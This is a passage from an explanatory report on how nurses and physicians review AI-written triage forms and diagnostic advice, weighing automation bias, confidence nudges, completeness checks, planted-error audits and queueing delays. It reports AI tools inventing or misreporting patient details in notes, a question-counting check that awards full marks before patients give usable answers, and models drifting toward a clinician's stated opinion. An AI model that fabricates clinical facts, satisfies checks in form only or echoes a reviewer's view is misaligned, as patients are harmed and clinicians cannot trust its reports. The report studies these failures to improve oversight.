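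The bottom row is the worrying one, but it rests on only 48 decisions. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 17.2 to 52.6 percent and from 79.2 to 100 percent, so the exact figures are unreliable, but chance probably does not explain the whole gap. The cause is less clear, because the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, and a physician who already doubted their own answer may have judged CORA's sources more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study cannot show whether displaying them helped or hurt overall.

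Links on a triage form should be easier to judge than dermatology references. A nurse needs no special knowledge to see that "a tight feeling high up" has become "indigestion". But a reply can seem to support an entry when it doesn't. Suppose the form links "Chest pain: no" to "no, nothing like that", the patient's typed reply to a question about stomach cramps. A hurried nurse would see the word "no" and move on. The link should therefore show the tool's question with the reply, and if the tool asked no question about an item, the entry should read "not asked".

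Explaining the tool's reasoning has also had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. The format of the explanation may matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists did best when a language model showed its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

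Some triage software already gives reasons for its recommendations. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a US tool that recommends a triage level from 1 to 5 for each patient, based on vital signs, the chief complaint and other arrival data, and gives the nurse its reasons in plain language. These reasons could help a nurse notice a wrongly entered heart rate, but they cannot include a symptom that the tool has no record of.

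### Warning colours

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings make physicians more careful. In their randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some of the physicians also saw a nudge, a cue that steers attention without restricting choices, which the group's earlier trial of faulty advice had not included.

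The nudge had two parts. The first was a line stating how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. The second was a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rate their confidence in the recommendation, and software compares the average with ChatGPT's test accuracy:

- Red: the average is below the test accuracy.
- Orange: the average is above it but below 100 percent.
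- Green: the average is 100 percent.

If the test accuracy were 90 percent and the models gave ratings of 95, 90 and 70, the average would be 85 and the light would be red.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a simple change to the screen can help, although the true benefit could be very small. The score measures the quality of physicians' reasoning, not how many of the planted errors they caught. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so either one might account for the gain.

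A traffic light would probably work less well on a triage form. The researchers planted the errors in the recommendations, and other models may recognise these more easily than errors a model makes naturally. More seriously, all three models would read the same conversation. If nobody asked the woman with indigestion about her breathing, they could all be confident in level 4, and the light might well be orange or green, which would give nurses a new reason to leave her waiting.

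### Withholding doubtful answers

A tool can leave out a doubtful suggestion, instead of marking it, and ask the clinician to decide. Developers often assume that clinicians then perform as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For one group, the screen replaced the AI's wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you".

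These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or, in a few cases, withheld a correct prediction:

| What clinicians saw | Treatment decisions that were correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI was deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the normal rate but did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a withheld prediction was not an opinion about the patient, yet many seem to have treated it as a sign that nothing was wrong. The test conditions were also unusually favorable, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, while a real tool would have to estimate which of its answers were wrong.

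Undertriage is the triage equivalent of a missed treatment, so a form that leaves the urgency level blank could make a nurse less worried, particularly if the rest of the form is complete. It would be safer if a blank level sent the nurse to the patient instead of letting the nurse choose a level from the screen. When the AI deferred, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, while the other clinicians missed 13 points more. Familiarity may help, but the study was too small to test that difference properly, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

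### Counting the questions

A completeness check tries to prevent missing entries before anyone reviews the form. Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, built one around eight features of a symptom that clinicians learn to ask about. Each feature has a value V, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the tool asks about it. The completeness score is the sum:

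σ = V₁ + V₂ + … + V₈

When the tool tries to finish the interview, the software checks whether σ equals 8. If it doesn't, the software blocks the handover and lists the missing features for the tool to ask about.

The weak point is when the software awards each mark. The tool attaches a label to every question, and the software sets V to 1 as soon as it sees the label, before the patient replies. The woman with indigestion could get full marks like this:

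| Feature | Her reply | V |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 10:40 | 1 |
| Location | High up | 1 |
| Duration | About 15 minutes | 1 |
| Character | Tight | 1 |
| What makes it better or worse | Doesn't know | 1 |
| Whether it spreads | No (she blames a tooth for her jaw pain) | 1 |
| Timing | Constant | 1 |
| Severity | 6 out of 10 | 1 |

Her score is 8, and the form passes. The check cannot detect that one answer is empty and another is wrong. It also cannot detect that breathlessness is missing, because the eight features do not include other symptoms. They also do not include medicines, past illnesses or vital signs.

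Srivastava and colleagues tested the check on 150 cases with simulated patients. The tool asked about an average of 2.4 features without the check and 6.4 with it. The average stayed below 8 mainly because the interview stopped after 15 turns and the case went on to diagnosis anyway. The interviews were more complete with the check, but the share of correct diagnoses fell from 38.0 to 32.7 percent. This difference of eight cases could be chance, but it gives no sign of improvement.

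The full system reached 49.3 percent. It combined the check with five separate attempts at a diagnosis, and a case counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared in any of them. The other versions had only one attempt. The researchers did not test five attempts without the check, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from asking more questions.

An emergency department would need a different check, one that counts usable answers, keeps "not known" separate from "no", and uses a list of red flags that fits the complaint. This check would still depend on the tool recognising the complaint. It must also never delay a patient who is getting worse. A patient too breathless to answer eight questions needs a nurse sooner than one who can answer them, so an unfinished interview should raise an alert.

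### The nurse's judgement before the tool's

If a nurse chooses an urgency level before seeing the tool's, the tool's level cannot influence that choice. The software can then display both levels and prompt a second review if they differ.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians worked through each case before seeing the AI's analysis, and others saw the analysis first. Physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources alone, 82 percent when they saw the AI's analysis second and 85 percent when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis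 first scored 8.9 points higher.

This result is weak evidence against asking the nurse first, because the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so being influenced by it usually helped. Judging first is meant to protect the reviewer when the tool is wrong, and this trial barely tested that because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's analysis. The CORA study gives a better idea of how strong the protection is. Every physician in it recorded an answer before seeing CORA's, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong.

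Clinicians' opinions can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's opinion. But in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it went after the physician, compared with 3 percent when it went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's view can push a model towards bad advice as well as good. A hospital should therefore withhold the nurse's triage level from the tool until the tool has recorded its own, because otherwise their agreement will be little evidence that the level is right.

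Judging first has a further advantage in triage that these studies could not measure, because their physicians read the same case as the AI. A nurse who sees the patient may notice sweating or ask about jaw pain. When the nurse and the AI disagree, a department could also use the more urgent triage level until someone resolves the disagreement. This would protect patients whom only one of them had undertriaged, but not those whom both had, and it would increase overtriage.

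### Asking the patient to confirm the summary

Only the patient can tell from memory whether a note misreports what they said. g-AMIE ends each interview by summarising what the patient said, asking whether the summary is accurate and inviting questions. It writes the physician's note afterwards, so the patient confirms the summary but never sees the note. Vedadi and colleagues report a 12.5 percent rate of invented or misreported details in the notes. In one case the note missed pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The patient might have caught that error if they had been able to read the note.

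Nobody appears to have compared triage forms with and without patient confirmation, and the g-AMIE study did not test this step separately. Patient confirmation should work best for facts the patient knows well, such as medicines, allergies and when the pain began. It is less likely to catch missing entries, because people tend to check only what is written. The woman with indigestion would probably confirm "indigestion", since that is her own explanation, and nothing in the summary would remind her of her jaw.

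The tool should ask patients separately about symptoms they have denied. The question "You told us you have no chest pain. Is that right?" gives a patient with chest tightness a chance to mention it, while a paragraph that ends with a list of absent symptoms is easy to approve. The tool could also ask whether there is something else the patient wants to discuss, wording that helped in the family-practice study that Sorin and Klang cite. Some patients will be too ill, frightened or unfamiliar with the language to check anything, so a patient's "yes" should never count as staff review.

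### Planted errors and correction rates

A hospital can measure its own catch rate by putting invented forms with known errors among the real ones. If reviewers correct 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 72 percent. By separating the results by type of error, the hospital could see whether nurses who are good at spotting wrong dates also notice a false denial.

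Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. In the earlier example of 200 forms a day, adding five test forms would raise the share with a dangerous error visible on the form from one in 67 to about one in 26. It is uncertain whether that would improve the catch rate, since participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted wrong advice even when errors were frequent.

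Test forms should describe invented patients, because altering a real patient's form could cause the delay that review is meant to prevent. Software must remove the test forms before they reach the queue. Nurses should know that the hospital uses them. If managers use the results to punish individuals, nurses will focus on recognising test forms. The method also measures only c, so a hospital would need an actor posing as a patient in the waiting room to test whether anyone discovers a fact that never entered the conversation.

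Many hospitals will find it easier to track how often reviewers change a form, but this correction rate is hard to interpret on its own. If p is the share of forms with an error, and each of those forms has just one, reviewers will correct a share p × v × c of all forms. A rate of 3 percent could mean that 5 percent of forms have errors and reviewers correct 60 percent of them, or that 30 percent have errors and reviewers correct 10 percent of them. The rate might fall because the tool has improved or because tired staff are correcting fewer of its errors.

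An edit count is a worse measure of review when it includes every edit. Reviewers in the g-AMIE study edited often, but independent raters judged that the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3 percent of cases. A useful record would separate changes to the urgency level or a red flag from changes to wording.

Correction rates are more informative when the hospital also tests reviewers with planted errors. If nurses correct real errors on 3 percent of forms and catch half of the planted ones, about 6 percent of forms probably contain a visible error, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Comparing reviewers can also help if the hospital assigns forms at random. If one nurse changes the urgency level on 6 percent of forms and another on 1 percent, differences between their forms are unlikely to explain the gap once each has reviewed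 many forms. An experienced nurse should check a sample of both nurses' forms, since the first may be overcorrecting.

### What remains untested in triage

No published trial appears to have tested any of these remedies on triage nurses reviewing AI-written forms. The completeness check was tested on the most similar task, but with simulated patients and with diagnosis as the outcome. Some working triage desks already display reasons beside a suggested level, but this does not show that the reasons help nurses reject a wrong level. The evidence for source links, traffic lights, withheld answers and the order of opinions comes from other clinical decisions. No comparable trial has tested whether planted errors, patient confirmation or correction rates improve review.

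A trial of manageable size could detect a rise in the catch rate from 50 to 65 percent. It would need about 170 planted errors in each group, or somewhat more because each nurse would review several forms. Researchers could use invented patients, so no real patients would be at risk. They would need to keep dangerous errors rare, give nurses realistic time and interruptions, and include actors playing patients with symptoms that the form leaves out. Without the actors, designs that help nurses read the form would score well, but the trial could not show whether any design prompts nurses to go and see the patient.

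## What review costs, and whether triage is safer with it

A trial of review would also need to compare triage as nurses do it now with the tool's output alone and with the tool's output reviewed by nurses. A perfect reviewer is the wrong standard because no triage desk has one. Review also takes nurses' time, so patients wait longer when the desk is busy.

### How often nurses assign the wrong level

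Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. The mistriage figures that Zhu and colleagues cite come from this study. The researchers judged each triage level by the care the patient went on to receive. A level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if staff later had to use, for example, a breathing tube or an urgent drug from a set list. A level 2 or 3 patient counted as overtriaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource.

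By this measure, nurses undertriaged 3.3 percent of patients and overtriaged 28.9 percent. The undertriage rate is low mainly because few patients are critically ill. The nurses' triage levels identified only 66 percent of those who were.

Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the measure uses facts that nobody had at triage. Many were minor. About a third of the undertriaged visits, or 1.1 percent of all visits, met a stricter definition that the researchers called meaningful undertriage.

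One group of errors looks preventable. In about 24,000 visits, nurses assigned level 3 to patients who later needed an urgent drug, which suggested they belonged in level 2. In half of those visits, the drug was concentrated dextrose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or a similar diabetes medicine. A question about diabetes medicines and a finger-prick blood sugar test might have caught many of these cases. An intake tool could ask everyone that question at any hour, but a person would still have to do the test.

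The undertriage rate varied threefold between hospitals, and the overtriage rate varied 2.5-fold. A tool that matched the average nurse could therefore make triage safer in one hospital and more dangerous in another, so each hospital needs its own baseline.

Undertriage is more common for conditions that are hard to recognise. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covered 5,929 patients from the same departments with a bleed around the brain, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. Nurses had undertriaged 36.7 percent of them, by the same kind of measure.

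### eTriage and nurses on the same patients

At an eTriage touchscreen, the patient enters personal details and picks a reason for coming. The software then asks a series of questions, and certain answers raise a flag and prompt further questions. It suggests a priority on a five-level scale modelled on the Manchester Triage System, which many UK hospitals use. eTriage follows fixed rules, so its results apply more to flowchart tools than to language models that choose their own questions.

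In *Agreement and validity of electronic patient self-triage (eTriage) with nurse triage*, Dickson, Dewar and colleagues compared 25,333 pairs of triage levels, one from eTriage and one from a nurse, from two UK hospitals. Agreement was poor, at 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. eTriage gave 10.1 percent of patients a less urgent level than the nurse did, and 59.2 percent a more urgent one.

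The researchers also checked eTriage and the nurses against what happened to patients, and eTriage did better at identifying those with high-acuity outcomes (88.5 percent, against 53.8 percent for the nurses). The confidence intervals are wide (78 to 95 percent and 41 to 66 percent), which suggests that the figures are based on only about 60 patients, so the gap amounts to about 20 people.

A tool that moves most patients to a more urgent level will catch more emergencies even if it can't distinguish urgent cases from others. If it put everyone at the top level, it would catch them all. eTriage also had higher specificity for low-risk patients, at 88.5 percent versus 80.6 percent. But specificity here, as usually defined, is the share of higher-risk patients whom a method keeps out of the low-risk group, so overtriage raises it too.

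These results suggest that a nurse's review does not always make a form safer. If the nurses had overruled eTriage every time they disagreed with it, the department would have used the nurses' levels and found 53.8 percent of the sickest patients. Accepting every higher level instead would have moved about 15,000 people up the queue, and when more than half of the patients move up, the urgent ones gain little. Review is safest when the nurse raises a level. Lowering one is often right, and a department cannot function without it, but the nurse should see the patient first.

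*Safety and Efficacy of Digital Check-in and Triage Kiosks in Emergency Departments*, a 2025 systematic review by Lammila-Escalera, Greenfield and colleagues, found only five studies of such kiosks, two of which measured safety. One was the eTriage study, and the other tested a tablet questionnaire on 429 patients in Canada.

| Compared with the nurse's level | Range in the two studies |
|---|---|
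| Same level | 27.0% to 30.7% |
| Less urgent level (undertriage) | 8.0% to 10.1% |
| More urgent level (overtriage) | 59.2% to 65.0% |

The California study compared nurses with patients' outcomes, while the kiosk studies compared kiosks with nurses, so setting these rates beside California's 3.3 percent undertriage doesn't show that kiosks are three times as dangerous. The standard used for comparison can greatly change the result. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, the ESI overtriaged 65.5 percent when the researchers judged it by where patients went after the emergency department.

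The evidence on waiting is mixed. The eTriage study reported that the median time to triage was 15 minutes shorter. The only randomised trial in the review tested a check-in kiosk. The kiosk identified patients four minutes sooner but, after adjustment, did not significantly change how long they waited for triage or a physician.

### King's College Hospital

In 2025 NHS England's London region began a programme to put self-check-in tools in emergency departments. It chose eTriage, and King's College Hospital was the first site. The programme's team commissioned Health Innovation Network's evaluation, *Emergency department digital front door solutions*, and eTriage's supplier contributed to its recommendations. The evaluation is therefore not fully independent, though it is more independent than a vendor's marketing material.

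About two-thirds of patients used the tool. The evaluators estimate that it saved staff 7,026 hours on registration, triage and directing patients to the right service between October 2025 and February 2026, or 10.4 minutes per patient. A triage assessment alone usually takes less than half that time, so much of the saving must come from clerical work. The hospital may not gain all of those hours, because staff needed training and the tool at first sent too many patients to the emergency department instead of the urgent treatment centre.

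The share of patients who had an initial assessment within 15 minutes rose from 5 to 77 percent compared with the same period a year earlier. The hospital had redesigned its front door and changed the provider of its urgent treatment centre at around the same time, so the rise cannot be credited to eTriage alone. Other national reporting may also give different figures, because it discards records with timestamps less than 60 seconds apart. An assessment that takes under a minute is unlikely to be a nurse's full assessment. A hospital could do very well on this target even if patients wait as long as before to be seen by staff.

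Clinical staff reported that confirmatory triage, the step where a clinician checks the tool's result, had become a pressure point. This is the most useful finding on the workload of review, though it was not quantified. Patients checked in faster (93 percent registered in under two minutes) and reached the next staff member sooner, but a faster kiosk does not speed up that person's work. More than half of patients also had some help with the screen, which takes staff or volunteer time.

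### Nurse, software or both

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared nurses, a model and the two combined at real triage desks. At six New York emergency departments, 574 nurses predicted at the end of triage whether each patient would be admitted, over 46,912 visits. A statistical model trained on 1.8 million earlier visits also predicted whether each patient would be admitted. The nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and the model 86.7 percent. Combining their predictions by a simple vote gave an accuracy of 86.2 percent, no improvement over the model alone.

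This is weaker evidence against having a nurse check the software than it seems, because the model's inputs included the vital signs, the ESI level and the triage notes, much of which was the nurses' work. Its score therefore measures how well software performs after a nurse has assessed the patient, whereas an intake tool questions the patient before that assessment.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here. The figures imply that about one patient in five was admitted, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right about 80 percent of the time. Sensitivity is more informative. The nurses identified 64.8 percent of admissions, and the model identified 70.8 percent at a lower threshold that slightly reduced its accuracy. Admission is also different from urgency, since a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same evening.

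Some hospitals already give triage nurses software advice but leave the decision to them. One example is TriageGO, a US tool that shows a recommended triage level with reasons. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, the multisite economic evaluation of TriageGO, has eight authors, three of whom work for the company Danaher Diagnostics, so hospitals have reason to want an independent evaluation as well.

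Trials with physicians had similar results to the New York study. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87 percent, slightly but not significantly higher than either group of physicians who used it. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) used cases adapted from primary care physicians' written questions to specialists. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans with and without AI help. Those with AI wrote better plans but still scored below many AI systems working alone, and they often left out the AI's good recommendations. If they had added all of its useful recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher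 than the AI, so the physicians were contributing something the AI lacked.

These physicians were too reluctant to accept the AI's output, whereas the usual worry about reviewers is automation bias, which makes people accept too much. Both errors can happen at the same triage desk, where a nurse might approve a wrong level 4 and later dismiss a correct red flag.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to triage. A written case gives the physician and the AI the same facts, already collected, whereas a triage nurse can examine the patient. The nurse also has much less than the 10 to 12 minutes per case that physicians took in the trial by Everett and colleagues, who caution that their findings need testing in real clinical settings. *First, do NOHARM* used cases that were mostly puzzling but not urgent. Its scoring covered harm to the patient in the case, whereas a wrong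 triage level also affects everyone behind that patient in the queue.

Evidence that software makes emergency patients safer is still limited. In a systematic review published in October, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of AI-assisted triage in adults. Given one patient who later deteriorated or needed critical care and one who didn't, the models ranked the sicker one higher about 87 percent of the time. The review also estimated that this might mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Three or four false alarms for each extra patient found would be a good trade-off in most departments. But these are projections from assumed rates, and the review found no proof that patients did better.

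### Minutes per form

Nobody appears to have timed nurses checking AI-written triage forms, but two studies of other tasks give a rough range. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in China of PreA, a chatbot that took patients' histories before specialist appointments. Physicians spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report. Most people can read about 60 words in that time, so they could read a short summary but would have far too little time to check it against a conversation.

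g-AMIE is at the other end, as its reviewers had the transcript, the note and a draft message to edit. Vedadi and colleagues report that review took about 60 percent of the time a physician needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier study. If the same ratio held for the three to five minutes that Mao and colleagues give for triage, a thorough check would take about two or three minutes. In the SINEH study, though, triage itself averaged only 2.4 minutes.

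For a department with 200 arrivals a day, this gives the following estimates:

| What the nurse does | Minutes per patient | Nurse hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the summary | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Checks the form against the transcript | 1.8 to 3 | 6 to 10 |
| Assesses the patient | 2.4 to 5 | 8 to 17 |

Checking the transcript thoroughly could take most of the time needed to assess the patient, and the department still has to assess the patient afterwards. A thorough check is therefore hard to justify for every form unless it shortens the assessment.

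An AI chatbot that interviews patients before a consultation may save physicians time even when they have to read its reports. In the PreA trial, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't. After subtracting the extra time spent reading the reports, physicians saved about 1.1 minutes per patient. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, mostly while they would have been waiting anyway. Participating physicians saw 15 percent more patients per shift than matched colleagues, and waiting times stayed the same.

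These were booked and walk-in visits to specialists, who could go straight to the point once they had a history. A triage nurse has less history-taking to skip and has to take vital signs however good the form is. Across medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies of time and found no overall saving, but the confidence interval was wide, from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

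A second AI model could do some of the checking without taking any nurse's time. Wu and colleagues found that having a second model review the first one's advice could reduce potentially harmful errors, provided the final reviewer was a strong model. Combining models from different companies worked better than using models from only one company. On a triage form, a second model could find contradictions and invented statements, but it could not supply facts missing from the conversation.

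### What a minute does to a queue

An extra minute per patient sounds harmless, and at four in the morning it probably is. At a busy desk, small additions have a much larger effect, because each patient waits for everyone ahead. Suppose one nurse assesses 12 arrivals an hour and spends s minutes on each. The nurse is busy for a share ρ of the time:

ρ = 12 × s / 60

If patients arrive at random and assessments vary widely in length, a standard formula gives the average wait before the nurse is free:

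wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows very quickly.

| What the nurse does for each patient | Minutes (s) | Share of time busy (ρ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the patient without a form | 4.0 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Reads the form for 15 seconds, then does the same assessment | 4.25 | 85% | 24 minutes |
| Checks the form for 45 seconds, then does the same assessment | 4.75 | 95% | 90 minutes |
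| Checks the form for a minute, then does the same assessment | 5.0 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| Reads the form for 15 seconds, then does an assessment shortened as much as PreA's consultations | 3.1 | 62% | 5 minutes |

The formula describes a long, steady flow of patients. A real rush would usually end, or a second nurse would arrive, before the average wait reached 90 minutes. The pattern is still realistic, and it may be part of what staff at King's noticed. A difference of less than a minute per patient can determine whether a form relieves the desk or overwhelms it, so a hospital should time its nurses before and after it introduces the tool.

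### Waiting for review against waiting after an error

Review is worth its delay if it saves urgent patients more waiting than it causes. The later study by Sax and colleagues shows roughly how much waiting an error causes by comparing undertriaged patients with correctly triaged ones who had the same condition, after adjusting for age, vital signs, main complaint and other factors.

| Condition | Minutes from arrival to | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged |
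|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed around the brain | Order for a head scan | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Bleed around the brain | Order for a blood-pressure drug | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| Torn aorta | Order for a chest scan | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Torn aorta | Order for a drug that eases strain on the aorta | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Torn aorta | Leaving the department, usually for surgery or a ward | 295 | 359 |

The delays to scans are fairly short, and the researchers doubt that 2.4 minutes matters. The 64 extra minutes for a torn aorta are more worrying because patients with the most dangerous kind of tear have a 0.5 to 2 percent risk of death for each hour after symptoms begin, according to earlier studies. Unusual symptoms that misled both the triage nurse and the doctors may have caused some of that delay.

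Heart attacks were the exception. Nurses placed 16 percent of these patients at level 3 or lower, yet their time to a heart tracing differed by less than a minute from that of the others. Every department in the study had a protocol under which triage nurses quickly arranged a tracing for patients who might be having a heart attack, whatever their level. This protected patients even when nobody noticed a triage error. But if staff used the form to decide who gets a tracing, a careless entry of "Chest pain: no" could keep the woman with indigestion from having one.

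The department in the earlier example has 200 arrivals and ten dangerous errors a day, and hurried reviewers with the transcript correct two of those errors. If each correction spares a patient 30 minutes of delay, review saves 60 minutes a day. In the California data, about 18 percent of patients were at level 1 or 2, which would be 36 people here. If every form has to wait two minutes for review, those 36 urgent patients wait a total of 72 extra minutes, which is more than the 60 minutes that review saves.

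The department can avoid most of that loss by letting urgent levels take effect at once and holding only the less urgent ones for review. The patients who wait for review are then those who can probably do so safely and the ten whom the tool placed too low. Those ten lose 20 minutes in total, while review saves 60. But if review adds eight minutes to the wait, as the 15-second glance did at the busy desk, they lose 80 minutes, and review again does more harm than good.

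Minutes are a crude measure, since half an hour may matter far more to one patient than to another. The numbers of errors and corrections are also invented. They still show that the same check can help patients on a quiet morning and hurt them on a crowded evening, when the department has the most forms and the fewest nurses free to review them.
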